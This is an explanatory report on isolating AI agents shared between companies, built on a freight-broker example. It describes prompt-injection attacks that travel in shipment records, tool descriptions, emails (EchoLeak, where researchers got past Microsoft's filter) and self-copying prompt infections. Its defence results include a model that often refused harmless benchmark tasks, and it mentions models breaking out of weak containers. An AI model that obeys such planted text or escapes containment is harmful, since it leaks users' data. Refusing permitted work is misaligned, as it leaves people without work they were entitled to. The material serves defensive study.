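A provider can let tenants' programs take turns on a chip, run them side by side, or divide the chip into fixed partitions. Programs that run side by side can disturb one another even when no one is attacking. Two of Abu Bakar's experiments shared GPUs with a live service, whose traffic made it impossible to establish a quiet baseline.

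Fixed partitions reduce this interference. NVIDIA's version, Multi-Instance GPU, divides a chip into up to seven parts, each with its own processing units and share of memory. The main drawback is that companies running the same model must each store a copy. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so the three freight companies would need about 48 gigabytes before storing any prompts. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so partitions are useful mainly for smaller models that a company runs for itself.

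Partitions are not completely separate either. In 2023, Zhang, Allen and colleagues reported that partitions on an NVIDIA A100 shared a component that translates memory addresses, and that programs in different partitions could communicate through it. Both programs had to cooperate, so this would be more useful for smuggling data out of a compromised system than for letting the warehouse spy on an honest broker.

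When programs take turns on a chip, one may be able to read data that the previous one left in memory. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw of this kind, called LeftoverLocals, in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The GPUs did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs. On one AMD card, the flaw exposed about 181 megabytes of data for each query to a small language model, enough to reconstruct the reply. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected. Providers can avoid the problem by clearing all of a GPU's memory before giving it to another tenant. This is easier when tenants keep the GPU for hours than when they alternate many times a second.

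### Keeping data from the provider

None of these measures protects tenants from the provider, whose staff could in principle read any tenant's memory. *Confidential computing* uses hardware to encrypt a tenant's data while programs are processing it. The hardware also supplies an *attestation*, a signed statement of which software is running, which the tenant can check before sending any data.

Zhu, Yin and colleagues tested language models on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs in 2024 and found that confidential computing reduced performance by less than 7% for most typical queries, and by almost nothing for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data between the main processor and the GPU. These transfers take up a smaller share of the time when the GPU has more work to do.

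Physical access remains a weakness. In October 2025, academic researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors using equipment attached to the server's memory. It also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Someone working in the data centre might be able to carry out this attack, but an outside customer could not do so over the internet.

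Encryption does not fix the cache leak. If all three freight companies use one model inside a single encrypted environment, the model still replies faster when it has stored results, and the companies can measure the difference.

### Which boundary suits which risk

| Risk | Suitable boundary | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An agent runs harmful code on its host | Virtual machine with few permissions | Memory and start-up time |
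| Another tenant infers a confidential prompt | Separate caches or salted lookup keys | Repeated processing, especially on a busy server |
| Another tenant slows the service | Quotas, or GPU partitions for private models | Idle capacity and duplicate models |
| The provider's staff read the data | Confidential computing | Under 7% for most queries in the 2024 tests |
| An unknown flaw in shared hardware exposes data | Dedicated hardware, cleared before each new tenant | Low use of expensive machines |

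An ordinary container is poor protection against the first risk, since capable models have broken out of weakly configured containers in tests. Dedicated hardware is the other extreme, but few companies can keep it busy. If each of the three freight companies used its own GPU 20% of the time, they would pay for three GPUs when one, busy 60% of the time, could do the same work.

For the hosted model, the companies could start by separating their caches. They would then not have to decide which sentences are secret, and the ten-tenant example suggests that the extra processing would be moderate if all three use the model every day. They could still share cached results for public text, such as customs tariff codes. Confidential computing would be worth adding if they did not trust the provider, and dedicated hardware if a leak would cost more than the idle machines.

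The broker has one option that does not require the provider's cooperation. Addagada notes that the cache can reuse only what comes before the first difference between two prompts, so the broker could start all of its prompts with the same long, random value and keep that value secret. Its own requests would still benefit from stored results, but outsiders could not match the opening. The broker would have to pay for processing the common instructions itself, as it would with a separate cache.

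## Can interface rules stop harmful instructions in permitted data and tools?

Separate caches stop other customers from inferring what a company sends to a hosted model, but they don't protect against harmful text that the company puts into its own prompts. The customs filer's agent has to read the shared shipment records to do its job, and some of that text comes from people the filer has never dealt with.

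Most software keeps commands and data apart. A spreadsheet can hold the words "delete this file" in a cell without deleting anything. But a language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a record as one stream of text, and only its training determines which parts it follows. Authentication can prove who sent a record, but it doesn't change how the model processes it, so a verified sender can pass on a harmful instruction without noticing.

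### An instruction that travels with a shipment

Suppose a shipper enters a cargo description on the broker's website and adds an instruction for any AI system that reads it. The instruction is to copy the importer's bank details into the notes on the shipment record, which the shipper can read. The broker's agent has no bank details, so it only saves the description.

The warehouse's agent reads the record when the container arrives. It then asks the customs filer's agent to prepare a declaration and includes the cargo description in its message. The customs filer's agent has the importer's bank details because it pays the import duty. It treats the whole message as a request from a known partner, so it prepares the declaration and copies the bank details into the notes.

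| Interface rule | Why it does not stop this attack | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The description is text of a permitted length | An instruction in the container number or date field |
| Proof of the sender's identity | The broker and the warehouse really did send the text | A stranger posing as the warehouse |
| Delegated access token | The customs filer's agent may add notes to this record | Changes to another customer's records |
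| Network allowlist | The records store is on the list | Sending the bank details to an unknown address |
| Signed logs | They record each step but block none | Later disputes over where the text came from |

These rules still limit the damage by confining the attack to one record and letting investigators trace the text back to the shipper. But none of them checks whether the customs filer wanted its agent to copy the bank details.

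### Prompt infection

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, showed that an injected instruction could also copy itself from agent to agent. They built chains of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page containing the instruction, and the others worked on its output. Part of the instruction made each agent repeat all of it to the next.

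Letting agents see only some of the earlier messages helped contain the attack but did not stop it. An instruction that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying version went further, although it succeeded about 20% less often than when every agent saw the full history.

The researchers also simulated a town in which agents talked in pairs and stored memories of their conversations. Starting from one agent, the instruction reached every agent in about five rounds when there were ten agents, and in about six when there were 20. It spread this far only because it also manipulated the model that rated each memory's importance. Without this manipulation, it died out after three rounds. A shared records store that used a language model to rank its notes might have the same weakness.

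One defence that Lee and Tiwari tested resembles authentication. They put the sending agent's name in front of each message to show the next agent that the text had not come from the user. Used alone, this reduced the attack's success rate by only 5%. Another defence marked agents' text with a special symbol. It stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after the researchers adapted the harmful instruction. The two defences together stopped every attack, but Lee and Tiwari wrote those attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might get through.

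The models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The weak effect of naming the sender is easier to generalise, because an agent told that a message came from the warehouse still has to decide what to do with the text.

### Attempts on Moltbook and a flaw in Copilot

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Riegler and Gautam's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, covers 19,802 posts made in the network's first 72 hours. Of these, 506 (2.6%) contained instructions aimed at agents that might read them. One account had published 60 posts, 59 of them duplicates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* calls the risk structural, because each agent's output becomes another's input.

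Riegler and Gautam describe the manipulation as effective, but their figure counts attempts, and they do not report how many agents obeyed. Moltbook was also not a test of authenticated interfaces. Fortune (2026) reports that the security company Wiz traced the site's claimed 1.5 million agents to roughly 17,000 people, and that the site could not tell an agent from a person running a script. Verified accounts would have made it easier to ban the account with 60 posts, but would not have prevented its first post.

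A larger study, *When Agents Talk* (2026), classified 18.28% of 228,684 Moltbook posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. That category is much broader than prompt injection, so the two percentages do not show that injection became more common.

A commercial product provides clearer evidence that agents with access to private data can be vulnerable. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An outsider could email instructions to an employee, and if Copilot retrieved that email while answering an unrelated question, it could leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Copilot processed text from outside the company together with the company's own documents, and the boundary between them failed. Microsoft already had a filter for such emails, but the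 researchers got past it. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

### Instructions inside tools

Tools can also carry instructions in their descriptions, which an agent reads to choose between tools. The tools' providers write these descriptions, and they enter the model's context alongside the operator's instructions. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious tool's description could change how an agent used trustworthy tools, even if the agent never used the malicious tool. The person approving a tool might see only its name or a short summary, while the model received the full description.

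For example, the broker might add a route planner from a new supplier. If the planner's description included an instruction to put customers' rates in the notes of every booking, the broker's agent might follow it. The booking tool would receive a valid request from the right sender, and its log would not show the route planner.

A tool can also change after the broker has approved it. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that an unofficial email tool for agents had worked normally for 15 versions before an update began secretly copying users' messages to an outside address. An approval tied only to the tool's name would have covered the harmful version too.

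One remedy is to tie the approval to a *hash*, a short code calculated from the exact text of the tool's description and schema. Changing even one word changes the hash. The broker's software can compare the hashes before each session and, if they differ, suspend the tool until somebody has reviewed the change. If the tool runs on the broker's own computers, the broker can also hash the program. It cannot do this for a tool on the supplier's computers, where the program can change while the description stays the same. For those tools, the broker has to rely on its contract with the supplier, narrow permissions and checks on what the tool returns.

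### Labelling data by origin

Structural defences are designed on the assumption that a model will sometimes obey text it shouldn't, and they limit what can happen when it does. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such defence, a Microsoft system called FIDES that labels data and uses ordinary code to check the labels before the agent acts.

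In one version of the scheme, a label lists everyone who could have written a piece of data and everyone who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, *A* and *B*, the labels combine as follows:

- writers(*A* and *B*) = writers(*A*) ∪ writers(*B*)
- readers(*A* and *B*) = readers(*A*) ∩ readers(*B*)

When a system combines two pieces of data, the result's list of possible writers includes everyone who may have written either piece, since any of them may have influenced it. Only readers with permission for both pieces may read the result.

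| Data | Possible writers | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Importer's bank details | Customs filer | Customs filer |
| Cargo description | Shipper | Shipper, broker, warehouse, customs filer |
| Anything based on both | Customs filer, shipper | Customs filer |

It is hard to establish which words in a prompt influenced a model's reply. FIDES therefore gives the reply the combined label of everything the model read. Before the agent uses a tool, the system can apply two rules:

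- The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted sources alone could have influenced that choice.
- The agent may send data somewhere only if everyone who can read the destination has permission to read the data.

Copying the bank details into the notes would break both rules, because the shipper's text had influenced the choice and because the shipper can read the notes but isn't permitted to read the bank details. The access token allowed the action because it recorded only what the agent could do, not what had led the agent to do it.

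### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Applied strictly, the first rule would make the customs filer's agent almost useless. Once the model had read a single cargo description, it could no longer file a declaration. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses actions, here called the planner. A declaration might then proceed as follows:

1. The agent retrieves the shipment record. Its software stores the cargo description separately and shows the planner only a placeholder, such as "description 1".
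2. The planner needs a tariff code, so it sends the placeholder to a second model. This model can read the description but has no tools.
3. The second model chooses a code. The software stores it under another placeholder, with a label showing that the shipper could have influenced it.
4. The planner asks the filing tool to submit the declaration, using the placeholder for the code. The software checks the labels, inserts the code and sends the declaration.

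The customs filer would have to let the filing tool accept a code that the shipper had influenced. The decision to file and the choice of recipient would still have to come from trusted text. The shipper's instruction now reaches only the second model, which cannot access the notes or the bank details. The instruction could still make that model choose the wrong tariff code.

When the planner needs to see an answer before it can continue, FIDES can restrict that answer to "yes" or "no", or to an item on a list. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice from 1,024 tariff codes carries ten bits (log₂ 1,024 = 10). Either amount is too little to convey a new written instruction, but enough to select a harmful option if the list contains one.

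The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues extended it in 2025 with CaMeL, a system whose planner writes the whole plan as a short computer program before the agent retrieves any outside data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that a custom interpreter then runs the program, tracking where each value came from and checking it against security policies before every tool call.

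Outside data can select a branch of the program but cannot add one. If the program requests an inspection for hazardous cargo and otherwise files immediately, a dishonest shipper can still avoid inspection by describing hazardous cargo as harmless.

### Security against completed work

Researchers often test these defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated workplace, travel, banking and messaging environments, and originally 629 security tests. Costa and colleagues used it with GPT-4o to compare an ordinary agent with FIDES. The table excludes attacks that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful, and the completion rates are averages across the four environments.

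| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks account for the perfect security score, and hiding untrusted text lets the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise block. FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used o1, a stronger model at the time.

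The zeros come partly from the design of the test. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real operator doesn't know which fields attackers will choose. They also treated tool descriptions as trusted, so their guarantee would not cover the malicious route planner.

Some of the lost tasks were ones the policy was meant to block. In the banking environment, several tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Similarly, a freight warehouse should obey an outsider's instruction to "keep below 5 degrees". A rule against following any instruction in a shipment record would stop harmful instructions, but the warehouse would also ignore the temperature limit and the cargo would spoil.

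### When the label disappears between agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a group of agents is secure if each uses CaMeL. In the main example, one agent retrieved job applicants' details from a database, and a coordinating agent asked a third to send a colleague a summary. An instruction hidden in the database did not change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator included the instruction's text in its request, and the third agent read it as part of that request and sent the applicants' details to an outsider as well as the colleague.

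The team calls this *boundary laundering*. The freight example has the same weakness. The warehouse's software may label the cargo description as untrusted, but the label disappears when the warehouse's agent puts the description into an ordinary message. The customs filer's agent then treats the shipper's words as the warehouse's request.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also show that this is a general problem for hierarchies of agents. An agent that reads text from an untrusted source can include it in an instruction to an agent below it, or return it to the agent above it, which can then include it in a new instruction. The proof assumes only that users can make requests that lead agents to pass on what they have read, which is much of what such systems are for.

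The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message one field for instructions and another for data. The sending agent's interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Information derived from that output has to go in the data field, where it keeps its label and the receiving planner cannot see it. The warehouse's instruction could be "Prepare a declaration for the attached shipment", with the cargo description attached as data.

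The team tested this on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents divided the work. Each table cell lists results for no CaMeL, CaMeL in each agent, and multi-CaMeL, in that order.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 27.8%, 13.4%, 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6%, 0.4%, 0.0% | 76.3%, 42.3%, 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1%, 0.5%, 0.0% | 78.4%, 38.1%, 24.7% |
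| GPT-5.5 | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 86.6%, 73.2%, 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 69.1%, 53.6%, 52.6% |

Across the five models, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and to zero with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents was a case of boundary laundering.

CaMeL reduced task completion much less for the two newest models. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks even when no attack was present, possibly because the benchmark's environment resembled an attack. Of the tasks it did not refuse, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 87.5% without CaMeL and 79.5% with multi-CaMeL.

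The GPT-5.5 row shows that the model completed about 21 percentage points less of its work with structural defences, in a test where no attack had succeeded without them. That could count against the defences, but the test used only attacks fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that large-scale tests with adaptive attackers have found some successful attacks against every leading model examined. Structural defences give up some completed work in exchange for a guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has tried yet. That exchange is probably worthwhile for an agent that pays import duty, and less so for one that drafts a staff roster for a manager to check.

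Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. If the shipment record had no arrival date, an ordinary agent could ask the broker for one, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if its plan already covered that case.

The guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes instructions from a single superior, whereas the three freight companies are equals that share a records store. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared stores and communication between equals to future work. Their interpreter can also miss some indirect influences on a value, so the software may occasionally fail to enforce the rule the guarantee depends on.

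*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a wider range of attacks, using 14 routes through a system of six agents. Four architectural defences reduced the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. But attackers can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 4.2% chance of success, 20 attempts would have about a 58% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.958²⁰).

### Filters and paraphrasing

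Filters are easier to add to an existing agent. A detector blocks incoming text that resembles an injected instruction. Paraphrasing rewrites the text before the agent reads it, to try to remove or weaken the instruction. But an accurate paraphrase of the cargo description might keep the instruction, and a less accurate one might change the cargo's weight.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, while under attack in AgentDojo, completed 60.9% of tasks with no defence but only 32.0% with a detector, perhaps because the detector blocked documents that the agent needed. Marking outside text to distinguish it from the user's request raised completion from 60.9% to 66.2%, and repeating the user's request raised it to 69.9%. These figures don't measure how many attacks succeeded. They may understate what agents could do, because some of the benchmark's attacks overwrote information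 that the task required.

Another option is to remove tools instead of text. Before starting, the model selects the tools it needs, and the software disables the others. In Costa and colleagues' test, this reduced successful injections from 152 to 20. Disabling tools would not help the customs filer if its agent needed to write notes, because the attack uses the same tool.

Defences that depend on recognising an attack generally perform much worse once testers adapt to them. They are still useful for removing crude attempts, such as the 59 duplicate posts on Moltbook, and for alerting an operator to an attempted attack. An operator should not rely on them as the only safeguard against a stranger's text triggering a payment.

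### What an interface standard could require

No interface standard can ensure that a language model ignores a harmful instruction. It can set requirements for the software around the model, which an auditor can test:

- **Separate fields:** Messages carry instructions and data separately, and the receiving agent's planner does not see untrusted data.
- **Fixed requests:** Operators choose from an agreed list where possible. "Keep below 5 degrees" becomes a temperature limit, with no room for an additional sentence.
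- **Labels that persist:** Software records who wrote each piece of data and who may read it, and keeps that label when an agent copies or summarises the data.
- **Checks before action:** Ordinary code checks the labels before an agent makes a payment, discloses confidential data or does anything else that is hard to undo.
- **Approval of exact versions:** Changing a tool's description or schema suspends its approval until someone reviews it.

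Separate fields, fixed requests and version checks need little new technology. MCP and A2A can already carry structured data alongside text, but the receiving agent may still fail to keep the two apart inside the model.

Labels are harder to use between companies because the customs filer cannot verify that the warehouse applied them correctly. A careless warehouse could label the shipper's words as its own. To protect itself, the customs filer can treat all free text from outside as untrusted, whatever its label, and accept only a short list of requests from the warehouse. The list could include "Prepare a declaration", but any payment would need approval from the customs filer's own staff, so a wrong label could not authorise one. The warehouse's labels would still help with confidentiality and tracing.

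## How ordinary errors spread between isolated systems

The defences against planted instructions would not stop the broker's false arrival date, because it contains no instruction and its label correctly names the broker as the writer. An honest mistake like this can spread to the other companies through the shared records. The companies can also make the same mistake separately because their agents run on the same model, or all stop at once because a shared supplier has stopped. Isolation between tenants prevents none of these problems, and fixing one can make another worse.

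### Long chains and branching errors

Suppose it takes 50 steps to move a container from the ship to the customer, and the three companies' agents get each step right 99% of the time. If every step has to be right, the whole job succeeds only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). With the same agents, a check after each step that catches and corrects 80% of errors would reduce uncorrected errors from one step in 100 to one in 500, and raise the success rate to 90% (0.998⁵⁰).

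Both figures assume that errors are independent, that later steps never repair earlier ones, and that a single uncorrected error ruins the job. The second figure also assumes a check that works equally well at every step. Reid and colleagues observe that agents perform best in software engineering, where programs can test the output and errors show up quickly. In long-term planning there is no correct answer to test against, and early errors compound.

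One error in a shared record can also lead to several more. Suppose four agents read each wrong entry, and each has a 0.3 chance of accepting it and writing it into a new record that four other agents read. Each error then produces 1.2 more on average (4 × 0.3), so the number grows. If the chance is 0.2, each error produces only 0.8 more on average, and the errors die out after an average total of 5, counting the first (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5).

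Even at 0.3, about 60% of errors die out because the first few readers happen to reject them. A company could see several errors disappear this way and wrongly conclude that its system stops errors from spreading.

This calculation assumes that every reader is new, decides independently and reads the entry only once. The last assumption is the least realistic. If the false date stays in the records for five days and an agent reads it daily, with a 20% chance of accepting it each time, the agent has a 67% chance of accepting it at some point (1 − 0.8⁵). Each error then produces 2.7 others (4 × 0.67), so an error that would have died out now spreads. Correcting records quickly can matter as much as making agents harder to mislead.

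Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted a similar model to real groups of agents. It has three quantities:

- β is the chance, in each round, that one agent's message leads another to adopt the error.
- δ is the rate at which agents that have adopted the error drop it again.
- ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly the connections can amplify an error. If *n* agents all read one another's messages, ρ = *n* − 1.

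A rare error starts to grow if βρ is greater than δ. The fitted values for decentralised groups were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With three such agents, βρ would be 0.74, about 30 times δ, so the model predicts rapid growth. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the model predicts no runaway growth, but an error can still travel to the end of the chain.

### Errors in experiments

To measure this spread, Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. They tested six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents. In five of them, the error eventually reached every agent, even in some groups where one agent's job was to review the others' work.

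How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks organised around a supervising agent, an error that started with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. The freight companies have no supervising agent, but their shared records are in a similar position because all three agents read them.

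The experiment probably overstates the danger of an ordinary mistake, because the notice appeared in the operator's instructions, which developers train models to trust. When the researchers instead put a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it affected the final result in under 12% of runs for most combinations of framework and task.

Errors can also decrease as agents pass work along. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2026) studied chains of three agents that refined one another's answers. A score for factually inconsistent claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents seem to have lost some correct information while removing false claims. Such losses can matter in practice. For example, a warehouse can't plan a shift from a shipment summary that leaves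 out the arrival date, even if everything left in the summary is correct.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of failures in groups of agents, analysed 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. It identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results.

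Many of the systems already had a checker, but its checks were superficial. In the freight example, such a check would confirm that 4 March is a valid date without verifying the ship's due date with the port. Adding a check against the overall goal of the task improved success by 15.6% in one test. The failure rates need some caution because *MASIF* (2026), a later study of hidden failures, used only 1,048 of the records after excluding runs that had no verifiable outcome or that nobody could reproduce.

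Extra reviewers do not always help. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised one another's forecasts and the group suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found any real evidence.

In each of these experiments, a single research team set up every agent, and Cemri and colleagues appear to have used one model in each configuration. None of the experiments tested agents from different operators with private logs and competing interests. A warehouse might check another operator's data more carefully than its own, which would slow the spread of errors, but it would also have less information to check that data against.

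Operators could test their own agents to help predict how errors would spread through the combined system. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured whether each agent amplified, weakened or corrected the errors it received, then used those measurements to predict the spread of errors through the whole group. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the results (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. The tests covered six workflows but only three models, all from the Qwen family. The freight companies could make these measurements privately, but somebody would still have to collect them and know which agents read which records.

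Finding the source of an error afterwards is harder. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for groups of agents, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently diagnosed each of 536 failures, and a fourth reviewed their diagnoses and gave a final verdict. All three fully agreed with the verdict in only 35% of cases, and none of them did in 19%. The fourth person had the complete record of every run, but an investigator at the broker would have only the broker's part.

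### The same mistake at several companies

The broker could ask three models to interpret an ambiguous date and accept the majority's answer. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, their errors are independent and there are only two possible answers, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time:

- Exactly two models are wrong 2.7% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9).
- All three are wrong 0.1% of the time (0.1³).

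If the models make identical errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third models add cost without improving accuracy. Real models fall between this case and full independence. If half of each model's errors come from a common cause that misleads all three at once, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding more models with the same weakness cannot bring this below 5%.

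*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much models' errors overlap. The 60% agreement figure mentioned earlier comes from its set of 71 models. In a second set of 349 models, which answered 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If the freight companies all switched to better models, they might make fewer errors but share more of the ones that remained.

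The same study simulated a job market, which is closer to the situation of independent operators. Each of 20 firms ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some agreement between the rankings is legitimate, because good rankings should resemble one another, but an applicant whom all the models wrongly rank low is rejected by every firm.

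Shared errors also weaken checks. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading another model marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake. In the 50-step example, if the checker shares half of the agents' errors and catches none of those, it catches 40% of errors instead of 80%, and the success rate falls from 90% to 74%.

Buying from a different provider therefore does not ensure an independent check. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose pairs of models. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and compressed them, as in a zip file. If two texts share many patterns, they take up little more space compressed together than one does alone. The researchers used this to estimate how different two models were, after removing the effect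 of how often each character appeared.

The study then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, adjusting for questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, which is 48% lower. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning barely changed agreement (0.141 versus 0.139). The broker could use the compression test to choose a checking model without seeing inside either model. However, the result is a correlation, the study did not test complete agents, and even the most different pairs agreed more than chance would predict.

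### When a common supplier stops

Companies can also fail together without anyone producing a wrong answer. On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon Web Services lost access to a major database service in its Northern Virginia region. According to Amazon's published account, automated programs updating the service's entry in the internet's address system got out of step and left the entry empty, so customers' software could not find the database even though it still existed. The outage affected Snapchat, Signal and the AI search company Perplexity, among others.

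Amazon fixed the address entry in under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual machines until the following afternoon. Amazon's account does not describe any customer's system reaching another's. The isolation between customers apparently held, and their systems failed together because they all needed the same address entry.

Sharing a supplier does not always increase total disruption. Assume each supplier is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 9 hours a year, and different suppliers' outages are independent.

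| Situation | One common supplier | Three separate suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| All three freight companies stop at once | 0.1% of the time | 0.0000001% of the time |
| At least one company stops | 0.1% of the time | 0.3% of the time |

A container needs all three companies, so it would be delayed about three times as often if they used separate suppliers than if they shared one. But separate suppliers are better for a port that uses several brokers, any of which could take over from the others, because a common supplier could stop them all.

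A company can reduce its risk by adding a fallback supplier. If each supplier is down 0.1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down together for only about 30 seconds a year on average. But if both depend on one cloud region that is down 0.05% of the time, the company still loses access to both for more than 4 hours a year.

Such dependencies can be hard to see. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, includes data sources, software libraries, hardware and cloud providers in the AI supply chain. It warns that an attack on this chain can expose otherwise independent organisations to a common risk, and an accidental outage can spread through the same dependencies. Before paying for a second model, the broker should ask both suppliers which cloud regions and other services they depend on.

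### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Charles Perrow's *normal accident theory* helps explain why checking each company separately may not be enough. It concerns complex, tightly coupled systems, where accidents can come from unexpected interactions rather than the failure of a single part. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes a similar point about AI.

The theory, as Williams and Yampolskiy summarise it, also presents organisations with a dilemma. Central control makes a system simpler but couples its parts more tightly, while decentralisation does the opposite. If a single controller directed all three freight agents, they would not make contradictory plans, but one wrong date in the controller would immediately affect all of them.

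Researchers on *high-reliability organisations* replied that some hazardous systems run for long periods without a major accident. The organisational theorist Karl Weick found that the organisations behind them put safety first, kept backups, trained constantly (often with simulations), and let people close to a problem make decisions. A strong common culture kept those decisions consistent, so an organisation could have some of the benefits of both central control and decentralisation.

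Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by considering how organisations change over time. A good safety record can make people complacent, and everyday work slowly departs from the written procedures. The accident researcher Scott Snook called this *practical drift*. Warehouse staff might stop phoning the port to confirm dates after a year in which every date was right. The emergency plan would still rely on them knowing whom to call, so the companies would be unprepared to coordinate by hand when the hosted model failed.

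Shrivastava and colleagues also point out that an accident that is inevitable in theory may not happen within the system's working life. It is therefore more useful for the freight companies to ask how often accidents happen than whether one must eventually occur.

The high-reliability findings depend heavily on a common culture within one organisation, so they may not transfer fully to independent operators. The freight companies have only contracts and some common interests. They could still write joint drills into their contracts, such as moving containers without the hosted model for one morning every three months.

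### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Effect in the examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | Wrong outputs that others accept | Success over 50 steps rises from 61% to 90% | More time, more calls and some false alarms |
| Different models | The same error at several companies | Wrong majorities fall from 10% to 2.8% if errors are independent | Real models share many errors |
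| Delay before other agents use an entry | Wrong outputs that others accept | New cases per error fall from 1.2 to 0.6 if staff correct half the errors in time | Urgent and correct entries also wait |
| Fallback mode | Supplier outages | Average downtime falls from 9 hours a year to under a minute if outages are independent | Needs spare capacity and practice |
| Limits on delegation | Wrong outputs that others accept | New cases per error fall from 1.2 to 0.9 if three agents read each entry instead of four | Agents can share less work |

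An independent check needs evidence that does not come from the system it is checking. For an arrival date, that means the port's own schedule, not a second reading of the broker's record. The check Xie and colleagues designed splits each message into claims. It lets through claims that match confirmed information, blocks those that contradict it, and can send uncertain ones for further checks. This stopped the errors from affecting the final result in at least 89% of runs. But if the broker's false date is the first information anyone has about the ship, it contradicts nothing, so the system has to consult an outside source or pass the date on as uncertain.

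Checks can also cause confusion when they disagree. Williams and Yampolskiy cite Perrow's account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings. The companies should decide in advance which source to trust, or at least which actions must wait until someone resolves the conflict.

A fallback can be simpler than a complete second system. In *Looking Forward*, a book chapter on the reliability of AI agents, Xing and Lin (2025) recommend *graceful degradation*, in which a system under stress switches to simpler or more cautious behaviour. During a model outage, the warehouse could keep the previous day's roster and have staff handle urgent changes. This would be less efficient than the agent's usual plan, but it would not depend on the hosted model.

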